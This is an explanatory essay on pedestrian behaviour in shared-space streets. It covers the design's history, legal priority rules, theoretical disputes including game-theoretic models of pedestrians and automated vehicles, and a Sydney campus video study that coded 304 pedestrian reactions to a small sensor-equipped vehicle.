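# How pedestrians respond to a vehicle in shared space

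## Shared space and the kinds of encounter in it

Shared space is a way of designing streets and squares so that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers use the same ground with little or nothing to separate them. An ordinary street has a kerb between the footway and the carriageway, painted lanes, and signs and signals that show people when to wait. A shared space lacks some or all of these. Pedestrians can walk anywhere, vehicles can still drive through, and who goes first depends largely on what the people there do.

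The term "shared space" is imprecise because designers differ in how much they remove from the street. Kaparias, Bell and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioural analysis of interactions between pedestrians and vehicles in street designs*, treat it as an umbrella term for many treatments and warn against sorting whole streets into "shared" and "not shared". The Landscape Institute's *Designing Shared Space* (2019) blames the looseness of the term for a confused public debate. Shared space is often confused with a level surface, where footway and carriageway lie at the same height. Edquist and Corben (2012) distinguish the terms in *Potential application of Shared Space principles in urban road design*, a review for an Australian road safety trust. A level surface only lacks the vertical kerb. A shared surface lacks both kerbs and guidance strips, so nothing underfoot suggests where to walk or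 drive. Shared space is the wider idea of a public street that no longer exists solely to move vehicles. These differences affect what an observer can see, because a pedestrian can visibly step off a strip of darker paving for cars on a level street, but a uniform surface has no edge to step over.

### Dutch origins and spread

For much of the twentieth century planners protected pedestrians by keeping them away from traffic, with subways, footbridges and guardrails. Kaparias and colleagues trace this policy to the architect Le Corbusier in the 1930s and find its clearest statement in Colin Buchanan's British report *Traffic in Towns* (1963). In 1968 residents of Delft in the Netherlands took a different approach with the *woonerf*, or living street, a residential street where drivers go at walking pace and yield to people on foot, including children at play.

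Hans Monderman (1945–2008), a traffic engineer in the Dutch province of Friesland, extended the mixing of traffic from quiet residential streets to busier roads and junctions. His best-known scheme is the Laweiplein in the town of Drachten, where a roundabout set in a public square, with fountains and informal "courtesy" crossings, replaced a four-way junction that had traffic lights. Edquist and Corben give its peak traffic as 1,407 vehicles an hour in 2000 and 1,854 in 2005. Monderman reasoned that drivers who are unsure who has priority will slow down and pay attention to other people. Organisations of blind people, among others, have disputed this claim.

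The name caught on through a European project that Monderman led with the British urban designer Ben Hamilton-Baillie between 2004 and 2008. Schemes followed in Bohmte in Germany (2007), Ashford in Kent (2008) and Graz in Austria (2011), and Auckland converted several central streets. In London, the local council turned Exhibition Road, an 800-metre street of museums, from a dual carriageway into a single surface between mid-2008 and late 2011. By 2012 Edquist and Corben could find collision records for eighteen sites, most of them Dutch or British, which varied widely in how far their designers had applied the principles.

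### Who has priority in law

Kerbless streets that look the same can have different rules in different countries. Australia and New Zealand have a legal category, the shared zone, in which drivers must yield. Under rule 83 of the *Australian Road Rules* (2023), the model code for the country's states and territories, a driver in a shared zone must give way to any pedestrian in it, which means slowing down and, if necessary, stopping to avoid a collision. Under rule 81, a driver at a striped pedestrian crossing owes the same duty only to people on the crossing or entering it. In a shared zone the duty covers the whole area, so a driver must give way to someone walking up the middle with their back to the car as well as to someone crossing in front of it.

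Pedestrians have a duty too, though a weaker one. Rule 236, which the Australian motoring organisation NRMA reproduces in its *Road rules for pedestrians*, forbids them to obstruct a driver's path unreasonably. New Zealand's *Land Transport (Road User) Rule 2004* puts both duties into one clause: the driver must give way to a pedestrian in the zone, and the pedestrian must not "unduly impede the passage of any vehicle". The clause does not define how long a delay must be to count as undue. An observer therefore cannot tell whether a pedestrian who steps aside for a van is doing the driver a favour, obeying the law, or both.

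A New Zealand street becomes a shared zone only when the road authority passes a resolution with the force of a bylaw. A sign marks where the zone begins. *Shared zones*, guidance from the national transport agency NZTA, says drivers and cyclists should behave as guests there and keep to about walking pace. It also recommends the legal term "shared zone" over the older labels "shared space" and "home zone".

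Elsewhere, designers may deliberately leave priority open. Edquist and Corben consider this part of what shared space means, with road users negotiating right of way individually instead of relying on signs or signals. Kaparias and colleagues quote the British government's definition, in which all users share the space "rather than follow the clearly defined rules implied by more conventional ...". The Ashford scheme gave drivers, cyclists and pedestrians equal priority. Swiss law does not allow equal priority, because one party must always have right of way. In the Swiss equivalent of shared space, the *Begegnungszone* (encounter zone), pedestrians have it.

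A driver who stops for a pedestrian in an Australian shared zone is doing what the law requires, while the same stop in Ashford looks more like courtesy or caution. A count of who yields hides this difference if it records both as "driver gave way".

### British guidance since 2011

In Britain, official support for the design lasted less than seven years. The Department for Transport issued Local Transport Note 1/11 in October 2011 to help councils that wanted shared space, and urged them to involve local people and design for disabled users. In June 2018 DPTAC (2018), the committee that advises the department on disabled people's transport, published its view of the policy. A month later, according to Transport Network's *DfT 2030 'full accessibility' plan calls time on shared space*, the government asked councils to pause new schemes with a level surface and "temporarily" withdrew the 2011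 note.

In *Shared space schemes*, a letter to councils in September 2018, ministers Malthouse and Ghani (2018) limited the pause to level-surface schemes still at the design stage, mainly in busy places such as high streets and town centres. It did not cover new residential streets or quiet culs-de-sac, and councils could go on removing signs and signals in other traffic schemes. In July 2025 the transport minister Simon Lightwood (2025) confirmed in *Shared Spaces*, a written answer to Parliament, that this was still the position, and left changes to existing schemes to the councils. On 27 January 2026, CIHT, the British highway engineers' institution, reported in *Department for Transport set to Update Manual for Streets* (2026) that the department was finalising a new edition of its general street design manual. In *About shared spaces*, Active Travel England, the government's walking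 and cycling agency, still describes the design as possibly suitable for new housing without through traffic, and warns that it can cause problems for some disabled people.

### Crossing and passing encounters

An encounter is a situation in which a pedestrian and a vehicle may need to adjust to each other. In a crossing encounter, the pedestrian's path cuts across the vehicle's, for example when a man leaves a café and heads straight for the bookshop opposite while a delivery van is coming up the street. In a passing encounter, the two move along the same line, either head-on or one behind the other, for example when the van comes up behind two friends walking up the middle of the street.

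When a man crosses a van's path, one of them has to go first. If he stops, the van passes. If the driver slows, he is across within seconds. Two friends walking ahead of the van in the same direction would still be in its way if they stopped. Either they move aside, the driver steers round them, or the van follows at walking pace until someone turns off. They also have their backs to the van, so until they turn round they cannot make eye contact with the driver, on which much of the theory of shared space relies. Edquist and Corben point out that deaf pedestrians may get no warning of a vehicle behind them.

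Passing encounters of this sort are rare on an ordinary street because the kerb separates people walking along the footway from vehicles on the carriageway, so the two can pass without reacting to each other. New Zealand's Road User Rule reinforces this separation by requiring pedestrians to keep to the footpath where practicable and, away from a marked crossing, to cross at right angles to the kerb whenever possible. Walkers and vehicles therefore meet almost only when someone is crossing, and nearly everyone on a marked crossing is walking from one side to the other. Without a kerb and footway, people walking along the street are on the same ground as the vehicles travelling along it.

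Whether pedestrians use the middle of the street depends on the traffic. A Transport for London study cited by NZTA found that above about 100 vehicles an hour, people see it as a road to cross rather than a place to be. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory similarly found that adults would mingle with traffic below 90 vehicles an hour but treated the street as a conventional road at 110. If that holds generally, passing encounters should be common in quiet shared spaces and scarce in busy ones. Drachten's Laweiplein carried about eighteen times the London figure at its 2005 peak, so results from places like it are probably a poor guide to how friends walking up a quiet lane respond to a van.

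Automated vehicles drive themselves along their route, with or without a safety operator on board who can take over. Their makers study shared spaces because no signals or painted lines there determine when a vehicle may go. The software has to predict from people's movements whether they will stop, step aside or keep walking, and some of them may not have noticed the vehicle.

### Terms for what pedestrians do

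A movement adjustment is any change of path, speed or position that a person makes in response to the vehicle. Kaparias and colleagues used something close to this on Exhibition Road. They graded how far pedestrians and drivers changed pace and direction, and how hard drivers accelerated afterwards, because a single observer can record these by eye. They then used the pedestrians' grades as a measure of confidence, which is questionable because someone who keeps walking at the same speed in front of a car may be looking at a phone rather than feeling confident.

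Their scheme also leaves out drivers' responses where vehicles and pedestrians share space most closely. The researchers did not grade drivers whose vehicles were standing still or moving more slowly than the people around them, because they could hardly make out a response over such short distances.

Giving way, or yielding, means letting the other party go first, as the man outside the café does when he waits for the van. The term describes what people do, regardless of what the law requires, so a pedestrian can give way to a driver who was legally required to stop. Making way means moving out of the vehicle's path so that it can continue, as the friends do when they step to one side.

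An explicit signal is a gesture, nod, smile, word, horn or light that carries a message, as distinct from movement itself. A pedestrian who slows down very likely communicates something to the driver, but slowing is a movement adjustment. If the pedestrian also waves, only the wave is an explicit signal.

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits another road user, but researchers differ over how broadly to define it. Two friends who step aside for a van, for example, save the driver time but also get themselves out of its path. Researchers who ask only whether the driver benefited will count this as prosocial, while those who want evidence that the friends meant to help may not.

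Most of the evidence about these behaviours comes from naturalistic observation, which means recording people in their ordinary surroundings without instructing them. Kaparias and colleagues, for instance, used video of Exhibition Road taken before and after it was rebuilt. The advantage of this method is that the vehicles are real and the pedestrians are making their own journeys. Observers can measure when a pedestrian steps aside and how far she moves, but they have to infer whether she did it out of politeness, fear or habit.

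## What different observers expect pedestrians to do

People who design or study shared streets disagree about what a pedestrian will do when a vehicle comes, and why. Designers and their critics disagree about whether pedestrians can negotiate with drivers at all. Traffic researchers disagree about whether the two settle who goes first by movement alone or by something more like manners. The newest dispute is over whether pedestrians would exploit driverless vehicles or avoid them.

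### Negotiating as equals, or retreating

In *Shared Space* (2008), Hamilton-Baillie compares a street without signs or signals to a skating rink, where beginners and experts share the ice without rules. Skaters mostly go round in the same direction, beginners keep to the outside, and people avoid one another by watching and anticipating, although anyone hearing about a rink for the first time would expect injuries. Hamilton-Baillie thinks precise regulations would destroy this order. He believes the street can work in the same way, because drivers can follow the informal conventions that everyone else follows in a public place.

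Monderman had an explanation for why most streets do not work like that. *The Traffic Guru*, Vanderbilt's (2008) profile of the engineer, describes his distinction between the "traffic world" of the motorway, where everything looks alike and drivers follow simple instructions at speed, and the "social world" of a village, where people deal with one another directly. In his view, signs and painted lanes bring the motorway into the village, and a driver who has a lane and a speed limit assumes the space is his. "I don't want traffic behavior, I want social behavior," Monderman told Vanderbilt. *Hans Monderman*, a Project for Public Spaces page of his remarks, quotes him on priority: "Who has the right of way? I don't care."

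A driver slowed by uncertainty has time to look at the people ahead, and they can also tell what the driver is likely to do. In an interview with Bettum and Lillebye after a seminar in Oslo in 2010, Hamilton-Baillie said that humans evolved to anticipate and communicate at speeds up to that of a fit young hunter running, about 28 to 30 km/h. He gave the design speed of Ashford as 19 mph, roughly at that limit, and of New Road in Brighton as 12 to 14 mph. The evolutionary explanation is conjecture, but it can still be true that below some speed drivers and pedestrians have time to respond to each other. Who goes first can then depend on who arrived first or who is carrying a child.

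Hamilton-Baillie also relied on risk compensation, the theory that people take more risks when they feel safer and fewer when they feel less safe. *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that changes in behaviour can offset the benefit of a safety measure. Gerald Wilde went further with risk homeostasis theory, which holds that each person adjusts their behaviour until the danger they perceive matches their preferred level of risk. Designers of shared space use this idea by removing protection so that drivers will take more care. Monderman was pleased when residents of Drachten thought the rebuilt Laweiplein more dangerous, although accidents there had halved. If they had not felt less secure, he told Vanderbilt, he "would have changed it immediately". Hulse notes that researchers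 still dispute whether either theory is valid, especially Wilde's.

Monderman and Hamilton-Baillie differed about how widely the design could be used. Monderman said there were junctions in Drachten itself where he "wouldn't trust this solution", and he wanted engineers to study traffic volume, the shape of the junction and the mix of cars and cyclists before removing anything. Hamilton-Baillie told Bettum and Lillebye that slow, continuously flowing streets could carry 35,000 to 50,000 vehicles a day and still be part of the city. In 2008, however, he had conceded that the lack of a coherent body of research limited any firm conclusions.

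Monderman liked to demonstrate his case for shared space by walking backwards into the Laweiplein with his eyes closed while the traffic went round him. This showed that drivers there would accommodate a man behaving strangely in plain view, but not what a nervous person does at the edge of the square.

Moody and Melia argue in *Shared space* (2014) that shared space reduces risk largely by making both pedestrians and drivers uneasy. When the man leaving the café and the van driver are both unsure who goes first, the man has more reason to hold back because he could be killed, while the driver risks only a damaged bumper. If enough people hold back, walk round the edge or stay away, collisions will fall. Falling casualties, which advocates cite as a sign that drivers have become careful, could therefore mean that pedestrians have withdrawn. Moody and Melia cite an earlier critic, Methorst,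 who raised this possibility in 2007.

Unease may also wear off. Shared streets were still new to most road users, and Moody and Melia ask whether collisions will rise once drivers get used to them. By 2008, Hamilton-Baillie had seen few signs that courtesy at the Laweiplein was fading, but the junction had been open for only a few years.

Moody and Melia also think British advocates copied only part of the Dutch idea. The towns where Monderman worked kept much of their walking and cycling apart from general traffic, on routes that were safer and often quicker, but British advocates left this out. They also promised that shared space would get people out of their cars, which Monderman had not expected it to do.

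The official British evidence did not persuade Moody and Melia either. Before the 2011 guidance, the consultancy MVA studied ten sites for the Department for Transport and scored each on features such as the absence of kerbs, markings and crossings. Vehicles were slower at sites with higher scores, and MVA implied that the design had slowed them. Moody and Melia point out that engineers may have been more willing to remove kerbs, markings and crossings from streets where drivers were already slow. MVA also reported that every pedestrian in Ashford's Elwick Square followed a "desire line", the route a person would naturally choose. But MVA drew the lines after watching people walk, so someone who had already detoured round the traffic may have been recorded as following one, and it had only 30 observations. Moody and Melia marked out their zones before they filmed the same square, and found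 that most people diverted. The square carried up to 850 vehicles an hour, many times the flow at which British studies found that people stop mingling with traffic, so Moody and Melia's finding does not imply that people would divert on a quiet street.

Blind people's organisations object that the negotiation depends on sight. In RNIB's *Response to decision to reverse shared space scheme on Exhibition Road*, Sarah Lambert of the Royal National Institute of Blind People asks how sharing can be safe "if you can't make eye contact or see what's coming". A sighted person who dislikes negotiating can stand back where vehicles do not go. Childs, Thomas and colleagues (2010) explain in *Can shared surfaces be safely negotiated by blind and partially sighted people?* that the kerb is one of the main ways a blind person finds that area, although removing it may help people with wheelchairs or prams.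 The National Federation of the Blind of the UK petitioned the European Union on the same grounds in October 2019, according to Road Safety GB's *Shared spaces ‘simply do not work for blind people’* (2019). Hamilton-Baillie accepted that designers had to improve navigation for blind people. He described a square in Norrköping, Sweden, where a border of contrasting material gives some guidance underfoot, but reported that blind and partially sighted people there remained uneasy.

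Holmes, a member of the House of Lords and former Paralympian, reported in *Accidents by Design* that 63 per cent of survey respondents had had a negative experience of shared space and 35 per cent actively avoided it. The survey ran online in March and April 2015 and produced 614 completed questionnaires, according to Road Safety GB's *Shared spaces cause ‘confusion, chaos and catastrophe’* (2015). It cannot support his conclusion that planners had shut over a third of people out of their local community, because people with a grievance are more likely to fill in such a form. The answers do show that some people stay away, and a camera in the street cannot record them.

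### Movement alone, or movement and manners

Suppose the man from the café has not retreated, and the van is slowing for him. Dey and Terken (2017) and Lee and colleagues (2021) hold that the slowing is usually all he needs. Hulse cites both for the finding that only about 3 to 4 per cent of pedestrians signal explicitly to a driver. Merat, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *How do we study pedestrian interaction with Automated Vehicles?*, also suggest that pedestrians watch the vehicle and cross once they have established that it is yielding. They base this on observations at junctions without traffic lights in Leeds, Athens and Munich.

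A vehicle's movement might be enough to show pedestrians that the driver is giving way. Braking is already part of giving way, whereas a driver who waves may still roll forward. Everyone nearby can also see a vehicle slow down, but a hand behind a reflecting windscreen is easy to miss. Dey and Terken add that pedestrians seem to "consider the car as an entity" and do not distinguish it from the driver. If they are right, pedestrians may lose little when they can no longer see the driver's face. Hulse infers from the same remark that people may keep gesturing at a vehicle even when they can see nobody inside.

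On this account, drivers who seem kind may have a practical reason for giving way. In Merat and colleagues' preliminary analysis of their video, drivers mostly let pedestrians go when congestion had already slowed traffic, so the drivers lost little by giving way.

Other researchers think this leaves out much of what people on a street are doing. Wang and colleagues (2022) studied shared spaces in Sydney. They regard social norms as governing conduct there and include prosocial behaviour among pedestrians' reactions to a vehicle. Some sociologists take a related approach by analysing video of everyday conduct. Many of them work in ethnomethodology, the study of how people make ordinary activities orderly. They replay a few seconds of film many times and look at how each person's move shows what they took the other's last move to mean.

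On the social view, a driver who stops when he does not have to has done the pedestrian a favour, and both of them know it. The man from the café may raise a hand, or jog the last few steps to avoid keeping the van waiting, though neither is needed to avoid a collision once the van has stopped. One of the friends walking up the middle of the street may touch the other's arm to warn her that a van is behind them, and the two may wave the driver past. A low count of gestures does not refute this view, because courtesies can be rare and still matter, just as people notice a missing "thank you" though they say it in only a small fraction of their sentences.

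An observer who expects good manners in the street will see a pedestrian's jog as consideration, while Moody and Melia, who recorded pedestrians running across Elwick Square, connect such behaviour with anxiety about traffic. An observer cannot tell from the change of speed alone which explanation is right.

The two sides are also partly describing different places. Most of the evidence for movement comes from ordinary roads and junctions, where vehicles arrive fast and encounters last seconds. Lee and colleagues themselves speculated that explicit signals may be more frequent where vehicles are slow or people have more to negotiate, such as in shared space.

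### Millard-Ball's crossing game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models pedestrians who care only about time and injury. It uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) explains that pedestrians on most streets today lose this game, yielding even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and cannot rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted. Millard-Ball agrees with Moody and Melia on this point but disagrees with them about what happens when the driver is a computer.

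The table shows a simple version of the game, with illustrative numbers that are not Millard-Ball's own. Each outcome is given as the seconds lost by the pedestrian, then by the vehicle. A party that waits or stops loses five seconds, and a collision counts as a very long delay for both.

| | Vehicle stops | Vehicle keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, −5 | −10,000, −1,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |

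The pedestrian does best to cross if the vehicle is going to stop and to wait if it is going to keep going. The vehicle's best choice likewise depends on the pedestrian's. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which the pedestrian crosses and the vehicle stops, and one in which the pedestrian waits and the vehicle drives on. Which one occurs depends on what each side believes about the other, so the table alone does not determine it.

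Let *p* be the chance, as the pedestrian sees it, that the vehicle will not stop. He then loses 10,000 × *p* seconds on average by crossing and 5 seconds by waiting, so he should cross whenever *p* is below 5/10,000, or one in 2,000. If he thinks that one driver in 500 is too drunk or distracted to stop, he would lose 20 seconds on average by crossing, so he waits. If he knows that the vehicle will always stop, *p* is zero and he crosses every time. He also crosses if he thinks it will fail to stop once in 10,000 encounters, because his average loss is then only one second.

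Pedestrians wait for all human drivers because a few are dangerous, so drivers benefit from a threat that hardly any of them intend. An automated vehicle that reliably stops loses this advantage, because a pedestrian can make it brake just by stepping into the street. If twelve people a minute do this one after another, each taking five seconds, the vehicle never moves. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball on how this would feel to a passenger: "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

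The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The pedestrian can tell that the vehicle drives itself. While most vehicles still have human drivers, a wrong guess could kill him, and a safety operator in the front seat makes guessing harder.
- He believes that it will stop, and he is right. Millard-Ball makes this conditional on speeds and sight lines that leave enough room to brake. The Register (2016), reporting his argument, adds that people who do not know how the vehicles behave will discover it by meeting them.
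- He cares about nothing except time and injury. Embarrassment, sympathy for the passengers and the legal duty not to obstruct a driver unreasonably all count for zero. Scientific American, in presenting the argument, declared that local customs "will be irrelevant", which is exactly what people who see a social order in the street would deny.
- Each side makes one choice between two moves. Nobody edges forward, hesitates or steers round anybody.

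The game also describes only crossing encounters. The two friends walking ahead of the van won't reach the end of the street any sooner by staying in the middle. They can move aside in a step or two, and if they don't, they will have a vehicle close behind them. Even entirely selfish people might therefore make way for a vehicle they trust completely. If they do, Millard-Ball's argument is stronger for busy streets that people cross than for quiet streets that they walk along.

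*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) uses a model called Sequential Chicken, in which both parties choose between fast and slow repeatedly, rather than once, as they approach. Each becomes more likely to slow down as the distance shrinks. There is always some chance, though sometimes a tiny one, that the vehicle will not slow down, which gives the pedestrian a reason not to push in front every time.

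Soni and Fox tried the model on 27 people, each of whom crossed 20 times in front of a real self-driving vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and an experimenter on board held a switch that cut the power when released. Participants had to take small steps, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking pace. They yielded more as the vehicle came closer, much as the model predicts, but the penalty for a "collision" that best fitted their behaviour was only three seconds. Soni and Fox find this surprisingly small for a real collision, and suggest that people were protecting their personal space as well as avoiding contact. If so, a vehicle might deter people by coming uncomfortably close, without any risk of injury.

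Three of the crossings ended in an emergency stop. Those participants said they had been testing the person holding the switch and would not have been so aggressive without the switch. Millard-Ball predicts this behaviour, but the setting was artificial because people knew somebody was there to prevent an accident.

### Whether a strange vehicle makes people careful

Millard-Ball expects pedestrians to take less care when vehicles become safer. Hulse treats this prediction as similar to risk compensation, but applied to pedestrians instead of drivers. Hamilton-Baillie expects drivers to take more care when a street feels less safe.

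Others expect a driverless vehicle to unsettle people. One reason comes from uncertainty reduction theory, which the communication researchers Charles Berger and Richard Calabrese proposed in 1975 to explain first conversations between strangers. Strangers cannot predict each other, so each looks for information about the other to reduce their uncertainty. Pedestrians meeting a driverless shuttle are in a similar position, because they do not know whether it has detected them or how it will react if they step out. On this reasoning, they will watch it, hesitate and leave a wider gap than they would in front of a van.

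People's stated preferences about such vehicles fit this account. Merat and colleagues report that pedestrians and cyclists in Greece, France and Switzerland, interviewed after meeting slow automated shuttles, gave their highest rating to a message confirming that the vehicle had detected them. They also cite earlier experiments in which people felt unsafe crossing in front of a car whose driver seemed to be asleep, though someone else was secretly driving. However, people who want reassurance or say they feel uneasy may still step out without taking more care.

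The two expectations partly agree, because risk compensation depends on the danger a person perceives. A strange machine can seem riskier than a van even if it is much safer, and Wilde's theory also predicts that someone who thinks so will be cautious. The expectations differ mainly in what happens as people learn how the vehicle behaves. If it stops every time, their uncertainty should fall, and early caution could turn into the boldness that Millard-Ball predicts. If it sometimes brakes for no visible reason, or creeps forward when people expect it to wait, they may never trust it enough to take advantage of it.

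### Observations that would separate the two sides

Observing who adjusts first when a driver and a pedestrian are on course to meet would help decide between Monderman and his critics. If Monderman is right that uncertainty slows drivers and makes the two equals, the vehicle should often slow before the pedestrian does, and people should walk straight across. If his critics are right that people retreat, the pedestrian will stop first or take a longer route round the edge. To test this, researchers would have to film the same street before and after its conversion, at similar traffic levels, and decide which routes count as direct before filming. They would also need to count the older and blind people using the street, in case some have stopped coming, and to return after several years, in case the unease has worn off.

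The timing of each gesture could help resolve the dispute over signals. A wave can help settle who goes first only if it comes before either party has begun to give way and the other then acts on it. If hardly any gestures meet both conditions, movement settles priority, as Dey and Terken, and Lee and colleagues, hold. People give thanks after priority is settled, so an observer who stops recording once the vehicle has yielded will miss these thanks. Frequent thanks, or help that brings the helper no advantage, would show that people in the street are doing more than avoiding one another.

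To decide between Millard-Ball and those who expect caution, researchers would need to track the gaps that the same people accept in front of the same automated vehicle over weeks or months. A first meeting is not enough, because in Millard-Ball's account pedestrians can exploit the vehicle only after they learn that it always stops. The comparison should be a human-driven vehicle of the same size and speed on the same street. Millard-Ball is right about these people if they come to accept shorter gaps in front of the automated vehicle than in front of the human-driven one, and wrong if the gaps stay longer or shrink only until the two match.

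## The Sydney campus study: 304 reactions and how they were sorted

To measure who adjusts first, or whether a wave comes before or after someone gives way, researchers need a list of pedestrian behaviours and a rule for telling them apart. Wang, Hespanhol and colleagues (2022) drew up such a list in *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, using video of about 5.6 hours of driving in three shared spaces at the University of Sydney. They recorded 304 pedestrian reactions to the same small electric vehicle. Earlier field studies had mostly watched people crossing ordinary roads, and Wang and colleagues knew of no systematic study that covered so many kinds of behaviour in shared space. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026), a virtual-reality study of people meeting automated shuttles, describes the real-world datasets for shared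 space as few and limited in scale.

### Fifty-two drives across the campus

Before the pedestrian study began, roboticists at the university, including Stewart Worrall, one of the paper's four authors, had collected the footage between March 2018 and April 2019 for work on automated vehicles. *Developing and Testing Robust Autonomy* (2020), in which Zhou, Berrio and others introduced the dataset, is about checking whether algorithms that interpret camera images and laser scans are reliable. Berrio, Worrall and colleagues used the drives to keep a vehicle's map up to date as buildings on the campus went up and came down, in *Long-term map maintenance pipeline for autonomous vehicles* (2020). Nobody set out to provoke a reaction from pedestrians, but the engineers also chose the route and the cameras for purposes other than studying them.

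The vehicle looked like a golf cart and carried cameras, a laser scanner and labels that hinted at automation. It had the equipment to drive itself, but a person drove it throughout. The team aimed to drive a fixed route once a week but missed some weeks, completing 52 drives in 14 months. The route included ordinary roads, two pedestrian areas and an underground car park, but Wang and colleagues kept only the video from the pedestrian areas and the car park. This footage averaged about six and a half minutes and roughly six reactions per drive.

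The study mostly describes one street, Eastern Avenue, where 249 of the 304 reactions (82 per cent) took place. Another 49 took place at the Quadrangle and six in the car park. According to e-architect's *Sydney University Eastern Avenue, NSW* (2022), landscape architects finished turning Eastern Avenue from a place for cars into a pedestrian precinct in 2009. They moved 410 parking spaces underground, laid granite paving in two tones and added benches, raised grass beds and two lines of trees. Few vehicles use the avenue, unlike Elwick Square in Ashford. People chatted, drank coffee and took photographs in the street, and occasionally set up stalls, which is broadly consistent with the British research on quiet streets.

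The driver went at around 7.6 km/h, about one and a half times walking pace, and kept clear of people by slowing and steering. To be unobtrusive, the driver used the horn as little as possible, avoided communicating with pedestrians, and stopped only when people blocked the way. Some pedestrians who stepped aside might have kept walking if the driver had stopped for them.

Jiang, Worrall and Shan (2021) found higher speeds in another analysis of the same drives. In *What is the appropriate speed for an autonomous vehicle?*, they compared the driver's speed in nine of the recordings with the number of people in view. In shared areas the average was 14.7 km/h with no more than two people in view and 8.5 km/h with nine or more. Even the lower average is above 7.6 km/h. They left out stretches where turns, obstacles or speed bumps slowed the driver, which may explain part of the gap. Their figures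 still suggest that people on a nearly empty avenue met a faster vehicle than people in a crowd, a difference that Wang and colleagues' codes do not record.

### Three rounds of coding

Yiyuan Wang, the lead author, coded the drives in BORIS, a program that plays several camera views in sync and lets the viewer mark events. Wang began with the first 26 drives and no fixed categories, created codes to fit what the pedestrians did, and then went through the same drives again to make the codes consistent. All four authors, three interaction designers and an engineer, met to watch typical scenes and discuss the codes. Wang applied the improved codes to the other 26 drives, and the four met again and agreed on a final codebook, which Wang used to code all 52 drives.

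A viewer who starts without a list of categories can record behaviour that nobody would have thought to include, such as a passer-by directing traffic for a stranger, but the categories then depend on what that one viewer found worth noticing. In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Designing Affective External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles to Interact with Pedestrians*, Wang presents the field observation as part of a search for situations in which a vehicle might usefully express emotion, which may be why the codebook includes curiosity, smiles and apologies.

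The authors discussed the codes together, but they don't report having a second person code the same video independently. Such a check is still possible. *USyd Campus*, a web page that describes the dataset, says the footage has an open licence, but the page lists only 49 recordings and says the files for three weeks appear to be corrupted.

Wang recorded an interaction whenever a pedestrian, or several acting together, visibly reacted to the vehicle. The reaction could be a change in movement, a facial expression, a gesture or other body language, or something else connected with the vehicle. A group of friends who moved aside together counted as one interaction, as did a person walking alone who reacted, so 304 is the number of interactions, not people. Wang did not record anyone who walked past without a visible reaction.

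Wang watched footage from only the three forward-facing cameras, because the first 23 weeks have no other views and six views at once would have been too many to follow by eye. These cameras covered a wide area in front and to the sides, but missed reactions after the vehicle had passed, such as a person turning round to stare.

For each interaction Wang noted whether the person was alone or in a group, and coded the behaviour in three layers:

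- What the pedestrian was doing when the vehicle came. There were nine possibilities: walking towards the vehicle, ahead of it, alongside it or towards it from the side; waiting to cross; crossing ahead of it; standing ahead of it; standing aside; and sitting on a bench.
- The main reaction. Each interaction had exactly one.
- Any behaviour that accompanied the main reaction, such as a smile.

Suppose the two friends from the earlier example are walking up the middle of Eastern Avenue with the vehicle behind them. One looks round and touches the other's arm, both move to the left, and the second smiles at the driver. Wang would record this once, as a group walking ahead of the vehicle. The main reaction would be a change of path, accompanied by a warning to a companion and a smile.

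### What the pedestrians did

| Reaction | Interactions | Share of the 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Curious gazing | 128 | 42% |
| Changing path | 108 | 36% |
| Making way, from standing | 40 | 13% |
| Smiling | 27 | 9% |
| Alerting a companion | 25 | 8% |
| Stopping to give way | 22 | 7% |
| Nodding | 3 | 1% |
| Apologising | 3 | 1% |
| Gesturing to give way | 2 | 1% |
| Directing others so that the vehicle could pass | 2 | 1% |
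| Talking about the vehicle in a group | 2 | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one interaction can appear in several rows. The counts for gazing, changing path, making way and stopping add up to 298, so these account for nearly all the main reactions, and most of the smiles and warnings must have accompanied one of them. In 170 interactions, or 56 per cent, people mainly reacted by adjusting their movement. In most of the others they simply looked.

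The label "curious gazing" is partly an interpretation. Wang used it when people turned their head or body to keep looking at the vehicle, or looked away and back several times. They may have been curious about a golf cart covered in sensors, or they may have watched it because they did not trust it. The rule probably also misses some staring, because someone walking straight towards the vehicle can watch it without turning.

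At least 101 of the 108 path changes happened in passing encounters, with the pedestrian walking along the same line as the vehicle, either towards it (69) or ahead of it (32). The 22 people or groups who stopped to let the vehicle go first were in situations more like a crossing, for example approaching from the side. In *From Passersby to Placemaking*, Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026) cite the observation as showing that a pedestrian and a vehicle approaching each other was the most frequent kind of encounter there, and they built a virtual-reality test of vehicle lights around it. The study shows this only for encounters that produced a visible reaction in front of the cameras.

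Wang and colleagues used "making way" more narrowly than its ordinary sense, so that row counts only people who were standing near the vehicle and moved. They coded people who stepped aside while walking as changing path. In the ordinary sense, up to 148 interactions could involve making way, though some path changes may have been slight swerves that the driver did not need.

Pedestrians smiled and gazed in seven interactions, and smiled and changed path in another seven. Of the three people who apologised, two said "sorry" and one made a gesture. Wang and colleagues point out that a smile or nod could have been meant for the vehicle, the driver or both. People clearly addressed the driver in only four interactions. One person waved a greeting and three stopped to talk, one of them handing out free baked goods. The driver avoided signalling, so people who might have exchanged nods with an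 ordinary motorist got little response.

### Two people who cleared the way

Wang and colleagues describe two episodes in which someone directed other people so the vehicle could pass. In one, six people playing with a ball took up much of the space in front of the vehicle. One player noticed it and crossed his hands in front of his chest to tell the others to stop. He then got everyone to leave a path and gestured to the driver to come through.

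In the other, a wheelchair user and two helpers were blocking the narrow entrance to Eastern Avenue without realising the vehicle was there. It waited for two and a half minutes. An elderly woman passing by saw this, spoke to the three and guided them out of the entrance. She watched the vehicle go through, and smiled and nodded at the driver.

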